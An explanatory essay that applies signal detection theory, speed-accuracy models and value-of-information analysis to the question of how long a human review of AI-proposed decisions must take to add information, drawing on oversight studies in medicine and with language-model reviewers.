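# How Long a Review Must Take to Add Information

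## What it means for a review to add information

Many organisations have software propose a decision, which a person then approves or rejects before it takes effect. The software may read a scan, score a loan application or flag an insurance claim, and the reviewer's job is to catch its mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of AI systems in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. How much a reviewer contributes depends partly on time. If the review ends before the reviewer can distinguish wrong proposals from sound ones at all, it adds no information.

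Take a physician with headphones on, sitting at a laptop. The screen shows a patient's age group and sex, and the verdict of an AI system on a recording of the patient's heart: normal. The physician plays the recording, listens for five seconds, hears nothing amiss and agrees. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, put 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, through forty decisions of this sort. (The five seconds are an assumption; participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.)

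The reviewer may agree because the heart is healthy, because five seconds were too few to hear a murmur, or because the word "normal" had led them to decide before the sound began. Telling these explanations apart takes many reviews and a record of which verdicts were wrong.

### Four outcomes and two rates

In the simplest description of a review, a proposal is either wrong or sound, and the reviewer either rejects or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes. This description comes from signal detection theory. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) recounts that engineers first developed the theory for radio receivers picking signals out of noise, and that psychologists extended it to human observers in the 1950s.

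| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong | catch | miss |
| Proposal is sound | false alarm | correct approval |

Two numbers are enough to fill in the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects; the literature calls it the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Misses and correct approvals are whatever these two leave over. A third number, the error rate, is the share of items reaching the reviewer that are wrong, and it describes the software and its caseload, so a reviewer can get neither credit nor blame for it. (An agreement rate, the share of all items approved, mixes the three together, which makes it hard to read.)

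The heart-sound experiment shows how little a catch rate means by itself. Schlicker and colleagues made the AI worse in steps, until its verdict was wrong in every one of the last ten trials. The physicians still gave the correct answer in 58% of those trials. With only two answers available, being correct meant contradicting the AI, so 58% was their catch rate. That rate alone doesn't show that they could hear when the AI was wrong. The AI gave no correct verdicts in those trials, so there was no false-alarm rate to compare it with, and a physician who had simply started to contradict the AI a little more than half the time would have scored the same. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable.

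### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can catch a high share of wrong items by distinguishing them from sound ones, or by rejecting many items of both kinds. Signal detection theory has separate measures for the ability to distinguish items and the tendency to reject them.

Suppose that every item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how faulty it looks. Wrong items look faultier on average, but impressions vary, so the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each curve spreads, and the basic model gives both curves the same spread, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell wrong from sound. The criterion, written c, is the point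 along the scale of impressions beyond which the reviewer rejects. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, researchers move such rates slightly toward 50% before computing anything. A criterion c of zero puts the line midway between the two peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before rejecting, and a negative c means that a little is enough.

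Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, and each catches 45 of the 50, a catch rate of 90%. The first also rejects 10% of the sound items, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. The second rejects 90% of the sound items, which gives d′ = 0 and c = −1.28.

The first reviewer approves 860 items, five of them wrong, which lowers the error rate among approved items from 5% to 0.6%. The second approves only 100 items, but five of those are also wrong, so the error rate stays at 5% and the review has not separated wrong items from correct ones. A third reviewer, who rejects 2% of items regardless of content, also leaves the error rate at 5% among the 980 items approved (d′ = 0, c = 2.05).

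AI reviewers can have similar catch rates but very different false alarm rates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's list of requirements. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the fault. They caught at least 94.7% of the wrong recommendations in every condition. But one of Anthropic's Opus models rejected 22% of the sound recommendations when it saw no account of how the assistant had reached them, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 96% when each came with a long account of the checks supposedly made.

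Across all five models, adding the long account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not drop (d′ was 2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it), but the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell because the models began to reject on less evidence, not because they got worse at seeing faults. The d′ values are less reliable than the false-alarm rates, which need no adjustment, because catch rates were so close to 100% that d′ depends on how far the analyst adjusts them.

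### When a review adds information

These examples point to a simple test. A review adds information only if approval is likelier for sound items than for wrong ones. That is the same as a catch rate above the false-alarm rate, or a d′ above zero, and it is also the same as a lower error rate among approved items than among incoming ones. The criterion plays no part, except that a reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything cannot pass. (A reviewer who reliably got things backwards would be informative in principle, to anyone who knew to do the opposite. The test does not count that.)

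Adding information is a low standard for a review. Qwen3-Next meets it because it approved 4% of the sound recommendations and almost none of the wrong ones, but it wrongly flagged the other 96% of the sound ones, and few people would want a reviewer like that. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard by reserving the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality.

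A review can add information and still make decisions worse. In the first ten heart-sound trials, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the physicians who saw its verdicts were right 81% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues do not split this figure into catches and false alarms, but a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong verdicts and rejects 16% of sound ones would lower accuracy from 90% to about 82%. That reviewer's d′ is about 1.25, well above zero, so the review adds information. Accuracy still falls because there are nine sound verdicts for every wrong one, and the reviewer therefore rejects more sound verdicts than wrong ones.

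Schlicker and colleagues suggest two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would unaided. In their study, physicians working with the AI did no better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and did worse than they would have unaided once it was failing.

Having a d′ above zero is a low bar, but it should still come first, because a reviewer whose d′ is zero does no better than a weighted coin, and the rejections contain no information to use. If d′ is above zero, someone can try to make better use of the rejections by moving the criterion to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, or by sending rejected items to a second reviewer.

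### Signal detection applied to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argued for treating oversight of AI in these terms. Laws and guidelines call for oversight as a way to reduce risk. Oversight can hardly do so unless people reliably detect errors, so a theory of oversight has to explain detection. By "error" they mean both inaccurate outputs, such as a scan put in the wrong class, and unfair ones. They then examine how the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity to errors and response bias (their term for the criterion).

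Distinguishing low sensitivity from a badly placed criterion matters in practice because they have different remedies. Better evidence, a more skilled reviewer or more time can improve low sensitivity. More time may do nothing for a badly placed criterion, which needs different instructions or incentives.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the framework to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on topics including skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. They count a "hit" when a person follows correct advice, so their figures must be reversed to match the terms used above. The AI's advice contradicted the person's own judgement in about a third of cases. People then rejected the advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6, so people mostly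 stuck to their own view when they disagreed with the AI, and whether the advice was correct made only a modest difference. The figures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, including those where both were wrong and nobody caught the error.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The recommendation lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they wanted before declaring a theme present, but sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. Decision times did differ significantly, averaging 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the exploring tools. The slower group improved most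 between the practice trials and the test, but its sensitivity was not clearly better. A long review time alone is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer could tell wrong from sound.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe reviewers as noticing cues one after another and adding up the evidence until it warrants stepping in. For that to work, the cues have to be available, and the reviewer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues list too little presentation time among the things that impede detection, but more time doesn't help when a cue is missing altogether.

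### What the two-by-two table leaves out

Real faults come in degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where the rules they cite define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. In practice, controllers judge the situation rather than apply that cutoff. Two planes 8 miles apart may call for urgent action when many aircraft are climbing and descending, while two planes 6 miles apart in level cruise may cause no concern. Parasuraman and colleagues propose giving each event a degree of "signal" between 0 and 1, so that one response can count partly as a hit and partly as a false alarm. According to *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2020), this graded method yields higher sensitivity scores than the standard one when it is unclear which category an event belongs to. A study that classes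 every borderline item as either "wrong" or "sound" may therefore underrate its reviewers.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as wrong. A hiring tool's shortlist can be fair by one definition and unfair by another, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can measure how often reviewers catch unfairness. Whether a reviewer's rejection is a catch or a false alarm can depend on that choice, and more reviewing time cannot settle which standard to use.

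Reviewers also have no way to see some errors. Suppose software transcribes a police interview and gets a word wrong in a way that still makes sense. A reviewer who has the transcript but no recording will not find the mistake, even after an hour of reading. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites the objection that people often cannot second-guess an AI system's output except where the failure is obvious, and it recommends that an examiner verify the transcript's content. Chen and colleagues report near-perfect catch rates, but the giveaway was always on the screen, so their results don't show how well the same models would catch concealed errors.

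Finally, a reviewer can have an excellent d′ and still prevent no harm, because they can't do anything about the errors they see. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require that the person have real power over the outcome, as well as enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. They describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.

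### Four meanings of "minimum time"

The question of how long a review must take has at least four answers, depending on what the time is meant to achieve.

- Until judgement beats chance: this can take a fraction of a second, because an overall impression of an image forms before the viewer has searched any part of it.
- Until the reviewer has taken in the material: this grows with the amount of material, so a thick file can take hours where a photograph takes seconds.
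- Until the reviewer has checked the material: this depends on the work needed to compare it with something else (a source document, a recalculation, a second test), and one line of a proof that takes ten seconds to read can take a day to verify.
- Until the check repays its cost: this depends on the error rate and on the damage a missed error does, so the same ten minutes can be a bargain on a drawing for a bridge and a waste on a spam filter.

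Only the time needed to beat chance corresponds directly to the test for added information, and that time varies with the kind of error. A reviewer who spots only the crudest faults has a d′ above zero, but may need much longer to detect any subtle ones.

The first three times may be close together for the physician with the headphones. Five seconds of recording contain about six heartbeats, and the physician has nothing else to review and can check the recording only by listening again or ordering another examination. The times differ more for a patient's file. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly spent a few seconds on each claim, which might be long enough to notice that a diagnosis and a treatment do not match but far too short to read the records behind them.

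## Theory: how accuracy grows with decision time

A few seconds are enough to check an insurance claim only if the reviewer's sensitivity rises quickly once the claim is on the screen. Psychologists have measured this rise for more than fifty years using much simpler material, such as drifting dots, tilted stripes or sentences that may be ungrammatical. They plot accuracy against time and use models of decision-making to try to explain the curve's shape and how it changes when people have to hurry.

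### The response-signal method

To measure how extra time affects accuracy, the experimenter has to control when people answer. Comparing quick and slow decisions is not enough if people choose when to stop, because they take longer over hard items, so their slow decisions can easily be the less accurate ones. *Fast and slow errors* points out that in the simplest version of the leading model, the time a decision takes is unrelated to whether it is right, as long as conditions stay the same.

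The response-signal method controls decision time with a cue, usually a tone. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates it to an experiment Reed published in 1973. The participant looks at an item, waits for the tone, and then answers almost at once. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives a response window of 300 milliseconds or less, and researchers usually discard answers that fall outside it. The delay before the tone varies unpredictably, so participants cannot plan to be quick on one item and thorough on the next. An early tone forces them to answer from the evidence they have so far.

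Each delay yields a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and therefore a d′. Plotted against time (the delay plus the average time taken to answer the tone), these values form the speed-accuracy curve. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren gave the curve its usual equation, which Barbara Dosher and Brian McElree went on to use in studies of memory:

d′(t) = λ (1 − exp(−β (t − δ))) when t is later than δ

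d′(t) = 0 before that

The ceiling, λ, is the sensitivity a person approaches given unlimited time. The rate, β, determines how quickly sensitivity approaches that ceiling. The onset time, δ, is when sensitivity first rises above zero. In *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, where the task was to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, δ marks the end of the initial period when people answer at chance. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* combines rate and onset into one figure, δ + 1/β, the time at which sensitivity reaches about 63% of its ceiling.

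The table shows a hypothetical reviewer with a ceiling of 2.5, a rate of 0.5 per second and an onset time of one second. The last two columns assume a neutral criterion (c = 0).

| Time allowed | d′ | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second or less | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 seconds | 0.24 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 seconds | 1.6 | 79% | 21% |
| 5 seconds | 2.2 | 86% | 14% |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 | 89% | 11% |

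At 1.2 seconds, this reviewer barely passes the test for adding information. An experimenter would need more than 400 wrong items and as many sound ones to have an 80% chance of showing that a gap between 55% and 45% is not luck. Researchers therefore estimate the onset time by fitting the whole curve rather than looking for the first moment when accuracy rises above chance. At the other end of the table, increasing the time from five seconds to ten raises the catch rate by only three percentage points.

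Heitz describes a 2007 experiment, run with Engle, that shows why it helps to distinguish ceiling, rate and onset. Participants identified the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. On these strings, where the outer letters pointed to the wrong answer, people with high and low working-memory capacity began to beat chance at about the same time and ended up about equally accurate, but their accuracy rose at different rates in between. A test at a single intermediate deadline would have shown one group doing better, but not that more time would close the gap.

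A harder task can also change the rate while barely changing the onset. In *The elusive tradeoff* (1972), Swensson showed people nearly square rectangles and asked which way the longer side slanted. One participant, E.K., worked first with sides in the ratio 35 to 34 and then 85 to 84. Accuracy rose much more slowly with the second set, but the estimated onset stayed close to 0.3 seconds. Accuracy also had a visible ceiling with the harder set. Even in sessions where the penalty for one mistake equaled that for five to twenty seconds of delay, and E.K. slowed to an average of 0.83 seconds, the error rate did not fall below 3%. With the easier set it fell below 1%.

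The curve does not seem to be an artefact of the tone. Dambacher and Hubner (2013) had the same people do the same task with response signals and with ordinary deadlines. According to Heitz, the two procedures gave surprisingly similar results, though performance was somewhat lower with the signals, perhaps because listening for a tone takes attention.

### From Wald's test to the drift diffusion model

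The main explanation of the curve began as a method of quality control. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald, and Alan Turing independently, worked out how to choose between two hypotheses without collecting more evidence than necessary. In Wald's sequential test, an inspector deciding whether to reject a batch of goods examines one item at a time, updates the odds that the batch is bad, and stops when the odds reach a preset upper or lower limit, rather than fixing the sample size in advance.

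Heitz recounts how Becker tried this on people in 1958, with cards that each carried a letter. Suppose a pack is equally likely to contain two Ps for every Q or equal numbers of both. Each P drawn multiplies the odds in favour of the two-to-one pack by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. Someone who stops at odds of 4 to 1 either way will be wrong about 20% of the time and need about 15 cards on average. Stopping at 19 to 1 cuts mistakes to about 5% but takes about 45 cards. Becker's participants could draw as many cards as they wanted, and their choices roughly followed Wald's predictions.

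Multiplying odds amounts to adding logarithms, so the test can run on a single total that each P pushes up and each Q pulls down. Now let the cards come faster and faster while each one counts for less and less. The total stops moving in jumps and becomes a continuous, wobbling line. This is the drift diffusion model, which Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, describe as the continuous version of Wald's test. Over a very short time dt, the total x changes by

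dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average pull of the evidence per second, and a conspicuous fault has a larger drift than a subtle one. The term s dW is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of s² dt. The total starts at zero. If it reaches +a the reviewer rejects the item, and if it reaches −a the reviewer approves it. For a wrong item the drift is upward, and for a sound item it is equally strong downward. Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong limit anyway:

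chance of a mistake = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The quantity exp(2av/s²) gives the odds that the total has reached the correct limit, so odds of 19 to 1 leave one chance in twenty of a mistake, as in the card example. Taking in the item and pressing a key add a further stretch of time, which the model treats separately as non-decision time. With s set to 1, the formulas give:

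| Drift v | Limit a | Chance of a mistake | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 5.4 seconds |
| 0.25 | 2 | 27% | 3.7 seconds |

Raising the limit makes decisions more accurate but slower. The reviewer in the last row is as cautious as in the second, but the evidence is half as strong. The decision takes longer and is still wrong more than twice as often, so a long decision can indicate either a hard item or a careful reviewer.

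The procedure is optimal in Wald's sense, meaning that no other procedure needs fewer observations on average for the same accuracy. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) point out in *Diffusion Decision Model* that this holds only if the decision-maker knows how strong the evidence will be. When easy and hard items arrive in random order, no single pair of limits is right for all of them. Reviewers are usually in this position because they cannot tell beforehand how subtle the next fault will be.

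### Why doubling sensitivity takes four times as long

The calculation is simpler when the viewing time is fixed, as with a response signal, and the reviewer just answers according to whether the total is above or below zero. (This ignores cases where the total has already hit a limit before the tone.) After t seconds the total averages +vt for wrong items and −vt for sound ones, so the gap between the two groups is 2vt. Noise spreads each group out with a standard deviation of s√t, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. Dividing the gap by the spread gives

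d′ = 2vt / (s√t) = (2v/s) √t

With v = 0.5 and s = 1, d′ is 1 after one second, 2 after four seconds and 3 after nine.

This square-root law has no ceiling, and real observers do. One reason is that items differ. Ratcliff and colleagues describe the standard form of the model, in which drift varies from one trial to the next with a standard deviation η. That variation does not average out with longer viewing, because a faint fault stays faint. The formula becomes

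d′ = 2vt / √(s²t + η²t²)

which levels off at 2v/η. With v = 0.5 and η = 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5, the same as for the invented reviewer above.

People may also stop taking in evidence well before the display ends. Ratcliff and colleagues cite work on moving dots in which accuracy stopped improving once displays lasted about 400 milliseconds, whether the motion was easy or hard to see.

The exact shape of the curve is harder to establish than its general course. Swensson fitted four formulas, including one based on the square-root law, to five sets of results. Every formula accounted for more than 72% of the variation, and none was clearly best. They differed mainly at very high and very low accuracy, which is a problem for estimating the onset time because that estimate depends on the low end.

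### What deadlines and instructions to hurry change

In the diffusion model, the simplest way to decide faster is to lower both limits from the start. Another is to start with high limits and narrow them over time, so that a decision requires less and less evidence. An urgency signal, a multiplier that grows with time and magnifies the evidence while the limits stay fixed, has much the same effect. Slow decisions rest on as much evidence as quick ones when the limits are fixed, but if the limits collapse, the decisions made just before time runs out rest on the least evidence.

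Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020), in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, tested whether deadlines and instructions affect decisions differently. In their first experiment, 24 people judged the direction of moving dots under each combination of two instructions (be accurate, or be as speedy as possible) and two time rules (no deadline, or a cut-off at 1.35 seconds). When told to be accurate and given no deadline, they took 784 milliseconds on average and were right 89% of the time. With the same instruction and a deadline, they averaged 564 milliseconds and were right 84% of the time. When told to be speedy and given no deadline, they took about the same time, 571 milliseconds on average, but were right only 78% of the time.

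That six-point difference did not appear in the third experiment, where people judged which of two circles flashed more often. Accuracy there was 76% under both the same deadline and the speed instruction, at broadly similar average times. In all three experiments, though, the best of the fitted models had collapsing limits. Deadlines made the limits fall more steeply, while instructions changed how far apart they were at the start.

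When nobody imposes a deadline, fixed limits usually describe people's decisions better than collapsing limits do. Ratcliff and colleagues report a comparison across ten studies in which this was true of the great majority of the hundreds of participants. Most of the support for collapsing limits came from monkeys, or from people doing tasks designed for monkeys. The two sets of findings are compatible if people relax their standards during a decision mainly when a late answer is worthless.

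Neither kind of change in limits explains all the effects of hurrying. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people each make 5,000 decisions about the tilt of a striped patch that appeared for 33 milliseconds, with five levels of time pressure and five levels of contrast. The main analysis excludes five people who never managed the fastest pace. The other fifteen were barely above chance at the fastest level, with a d′ of 0.15 at an average of 277 milliseconds. At the next level they took 384 milliseconds and reached 0.93, so about a tenth of a second more took them from near-guessing to useful judgement on this very simple task.

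Rafiei and Rahnev then fitted a model in which time pressure could change only the limits and contrast could change only the drift. The model did not reproduce several patterns in the data, including the timing of mistakes. At the second-fastest level, mistakes were on average 38 milliseconds quicker than correct answers, and with no time pressure they were 51 milliseconds slower. The fitted model produced almost no difference between the two at any level. When the researchers fitted each condition separately, time pressure changed nearly all the parameters, and it affected the drift slightly more than the limits. Katsimpokis and colleagues similarly found that models fitted far worse when drift and non-decision time had to stay the same across conditions.

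Taken at face value, this means that hurrying lowers the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. But even the most flexible models fit the data imperfectly, so their "drift" parameter may be capturing something else. Either way, a hurried reviewer's accuracy has to be measured at that pace, because it can't be safely inferred from how well a relaxed reviewer does.

### The fast-guess model

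The fast-guess model, which Ollman proposed in 1966 and Yellott developed, explains the growth in accuracy without partial evidence. In this model, a person either guesses blindly as soon as an item appears or makes a full decision, and time pressure changes only how often they guess. Suppose a guess takes 0.2 seconds and is right half the time, and a full decision takes 0.6 seconds and is always right. Someone who guesses on half the items will average 0.4 seconds and 75% accuracy, although no single response takes 0.4 seconds or has a 75% chance of being right.

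The difference matters for review because a reviewer who averages 30 seconds per file might spend 30 seconds on each, or two seconds on half the files and 58 on the rest. More time per file would help in the first case. In the second, the reviewer approves half the files more or less unread but already spends enough time on the others.

Yellott found a way to estimate how long the full decisions take without knowing which answers were guesses. Blind guesses are right as often as they are wrong, so they cancel when the total time spent on mistakes is subtracted from the total time spent on correct answers. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* gives the formula:

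time of a full decision = (Pc × Tc − Pe × Te) / (Pc − Pe)

Pc and Pe are the shares of correct and mistaken answers, and Tc and Te are their average times. In the example, Pc is 0.75, Tc is 0.467 seconds, Pe is 0.25 and Te is 0.2 seconds, so the formula gives 0.6. If the fast-guess model is right, this number should stay the same however much people hurry. It did stay the same in Yellott's own experiments, which used an easy choice between colours.

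The fast-guess model fits harder tasks less well. It implies that accuracy rises in a straight line with average time as the share of guesses falls, and that mistakes are quicker than correct answers. On harder tasks, the straight line holds over part of the range at best, and mistakes are often slower than correct answers. Reed tested the model more directly by making people wait for a signal before responding, which prevented fast guesses, and accuracy still rose with time.

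Swensson's experiments are the most instructive because they at first seemed to confirm the model. Seven men earned points for correct answers and lost points, worth $1.38 per second, for every millisecond they took. Whatever the reward for being right, they either guessed or decided with about 90% accuracy. Their answer times fell into two clusters, with few between 240 and 280 milliseconds, so Swensson could identify the guesses, which averaged about 200 milliseconds.

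Swensson suspected that the payment scheme discouraged slightly informed answers. Accuracy stayed at chance until 80 to 100 milliseconds after a person could have guessed, and participants were charged for that time. A slightly informed answer therefore cost them much more than a guess and was hardly more likely to be right. In a later experiment, Swensson made the first 250 milliseconds free (300 for one man in later sessions). All three participants now traded accuracy for speed gradually, even after Swensson removed the fast guesses from the data. For them and for E.K., whose much larger rewards for accuracy had produced the same gradual tradeoff, the conservative test ruled out a mixture of guesses and full decisions in 67 of 86 conditions.

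So people can use partial evidence, but they may not try when it takes time to yield anything. Opening a long file could have the same effect on a reviewer paid by the number of files closed, though the delay would be minutes instead of a tenth of a second. Bogacz and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the diffusion model, in which guessing without looking earns the most per minute on a sufficiently hard task. But their own participants were, on average, slower and more accurate than they would have been under the strategy that paid best.

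### From a one-second judgement to a file

Ratcliff and colleagues present the diffusion model as an account of decisions that take a second or two. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists four conditions for the model to apply: evidence builds up continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and the task is fast. Reviewing a loan file meets none of them. The reviewer finds the income figure, looks for the payslip, compares the two and perhaps starts again with another figure. Most of the pages contain no information about the fault.

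The assumption of constant drift can fail even within two seconds. Ratcliff and colleagues describe response-signal experiments with sentences such as "a bird is a robin". When the signal comes early, people mostly answer "true", because birds and robins go together, but when it comes later they mostly answer "false". Sensitivity for such a statement is negative before it becomes positive. Similarly, a very short look at a plausible mistake in a report could make the reviewer more confident that it is correct.

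Tasks that show their evidence piece by piece, such as Becker's cards, are somewhat closer to reading a file. The diffusion model does not always fit how people behave in these tasks. Ratcliff and colleagues cite studies in which later pieces counted for more than earlier ones, and one that found the opposite. In one case, a model that ignored small pieces of evidence and added up only the large ones fitted the decision times better. It is not clear how people update a running judgement in memory, or how long each update takes.

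*Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews the use of these models outside the laboratory, for human behaviour in traffic, including versions with a single limit as well as the usual two. Single-limit models predict when a person responds rather than which of two answers they give. A reviewer whose silence counts as approval is in a similar position, because the item goes through unless evidence of a fault reaches the limit in time. However, traffic decisions are short, and the road is in plain view. Boag et al. (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, stress that sound conclusions depend on a close match between a model's assumptions and the task, so the models cannot be applied to reviews simply by stretching the time axis from seconds to minutes.

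The curve can be very different for a 40-page file with one fault. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be on any page, and a reviewer reads one page a minute and recognises the fault on reaching it. The chance of having found it is 25% after ten minutes and 50% after twenty, and it keeps rising in a straight line until the file ends. If the fault is on page 30, the reviewer gets no evidence of it from the first 29 minutes of careful reading.

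## Theory: when a short review is worth making

The speed-accuracy curve shows how sensitivity grows with time, but not whether the extra sensitivity is worth the extra time. A review is worth making only if it changes some decisions and those changes prevent more loss than the reviewer's time and the false alarms add.

In decision analysis, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two slightly different measures of it. In 1959 Schlaifer used the expected gain in money, and Howard later used the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. The two measures agree for a reviewer who only wants to minimize average loss. For that reviewer, the value of a check is the average loss from deciding without it minus the average loss from deciding after it, before subtracting the resources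 the check uses.

Suppose 1% of items are wrong, a miss (approving a wrong item) loses 20 units, and a false alarm (rejecting a correct one) loses 1. Approving everything loses 0.20 per item on average and rejecting everything loses 0.99, so without a review, approving everything is better. Even a perfect review would save only that 0.20, so no review can be worth more than 0.20 per item, however long it takes.

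### The best rule for rejecting

The likelihood ratio of a reviewer's impression is how many times more likely the impression is when the item is wrong than when it is sound. If the error rate is p, the odds that an item is wrong are p to 1 − p before the review, here 1 to 99. The impression multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, as each card did in Becker's experiment.

Approving a wrong item costs a miss and rejecting a sound one costs a false alarm, so rejecting is cheaper when

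odds that the item is wrong × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

Putting in the odds after the look gives the best rule:

reject when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the example, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/20, or 4.95. An item that just reaches this threshold has a 4.8% chance of being wrong, so most of the items a reviewer rejects under the rule may be sound. The threshold also rises as errors become rarer, which may partly explain why people searching scans and luggage images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

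The rule also determines the best criterion. In the bell-curve model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint between the peaks, so the best criterion is c = ln(4.95)/d′, or about 1.6/d′. It moves further from the midpoint as the evidence gets weaker.

| d′ | Best c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement rate | Share of expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
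| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 14% | 1.8% | 98% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 58% | 3.6% | 96% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | 2.1% | 97% | 73% |

A reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 should approve 9,997 items in every 10,000, and even then the review removes almost none of the expected loss. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), the same reviewer would catch 60% of the wrong items but also reject 40% of the sound ones, raising the average loss from 0.20 to 0.48. Approving nearly everything can therefore be the best use of a weak review, even though it may seem careless to an outsider.

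Suppose a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a colleague's time and a miss takes up 200. A look that reaches a d′ of 1 then saves about 6 seconds per item, so it is not worth making if it takes ten seconds. A look that reaches a d′ of 2 saves 48 seconds. The hypothetical reviewer of the speed-accuracy curve barely beat chance after 1.2 seconds, so a look that short saves too little time to measure. A three-second look by this reviewer saves the organisation 28 seconds per item, a five-second look saves 56, and a ten-second look saves 69.

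### Why the first moment of a review can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of exactly zero. Whitmeyer (2024) gives the intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few actions to choose from, each is best over a range of beliefs. If the decision-maker starts well inside one of these ranges, information that barely changes their belief cannot change their action. In the example, approving is best as long as the chance of an error is below 4.8%, and the reviewer initially puts that chance at 1%.

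*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) separates the result's conditions on the decision from its conditions on the evidence. The decision must have a single best action at the outset, and that action must not change abruptly when beliefs change slightly. The evidence must increase smoothly from zero, so that a tiny amount of it changes beliefs only a little.

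The first condition fails when approving and rejecting are equally good before the review. This happens at an error rate of 4.8%, where approving everything and rejecting everything lose the same amount. A look with a d′ of 0.5 then removes 20% of the expected loss, because even slight evidence is enough to decide between approving and rejecting. At an error rate of 1%, the same look removes 0.02%.

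Chade and Schlee show that the result holds whatever units are used to measure information. If the first bit of information costs something and is worth nothing, the net benefit falls before it rises. The sensible options are therefore to do no review or to do one of a certain length, and a very short review is worse than either.

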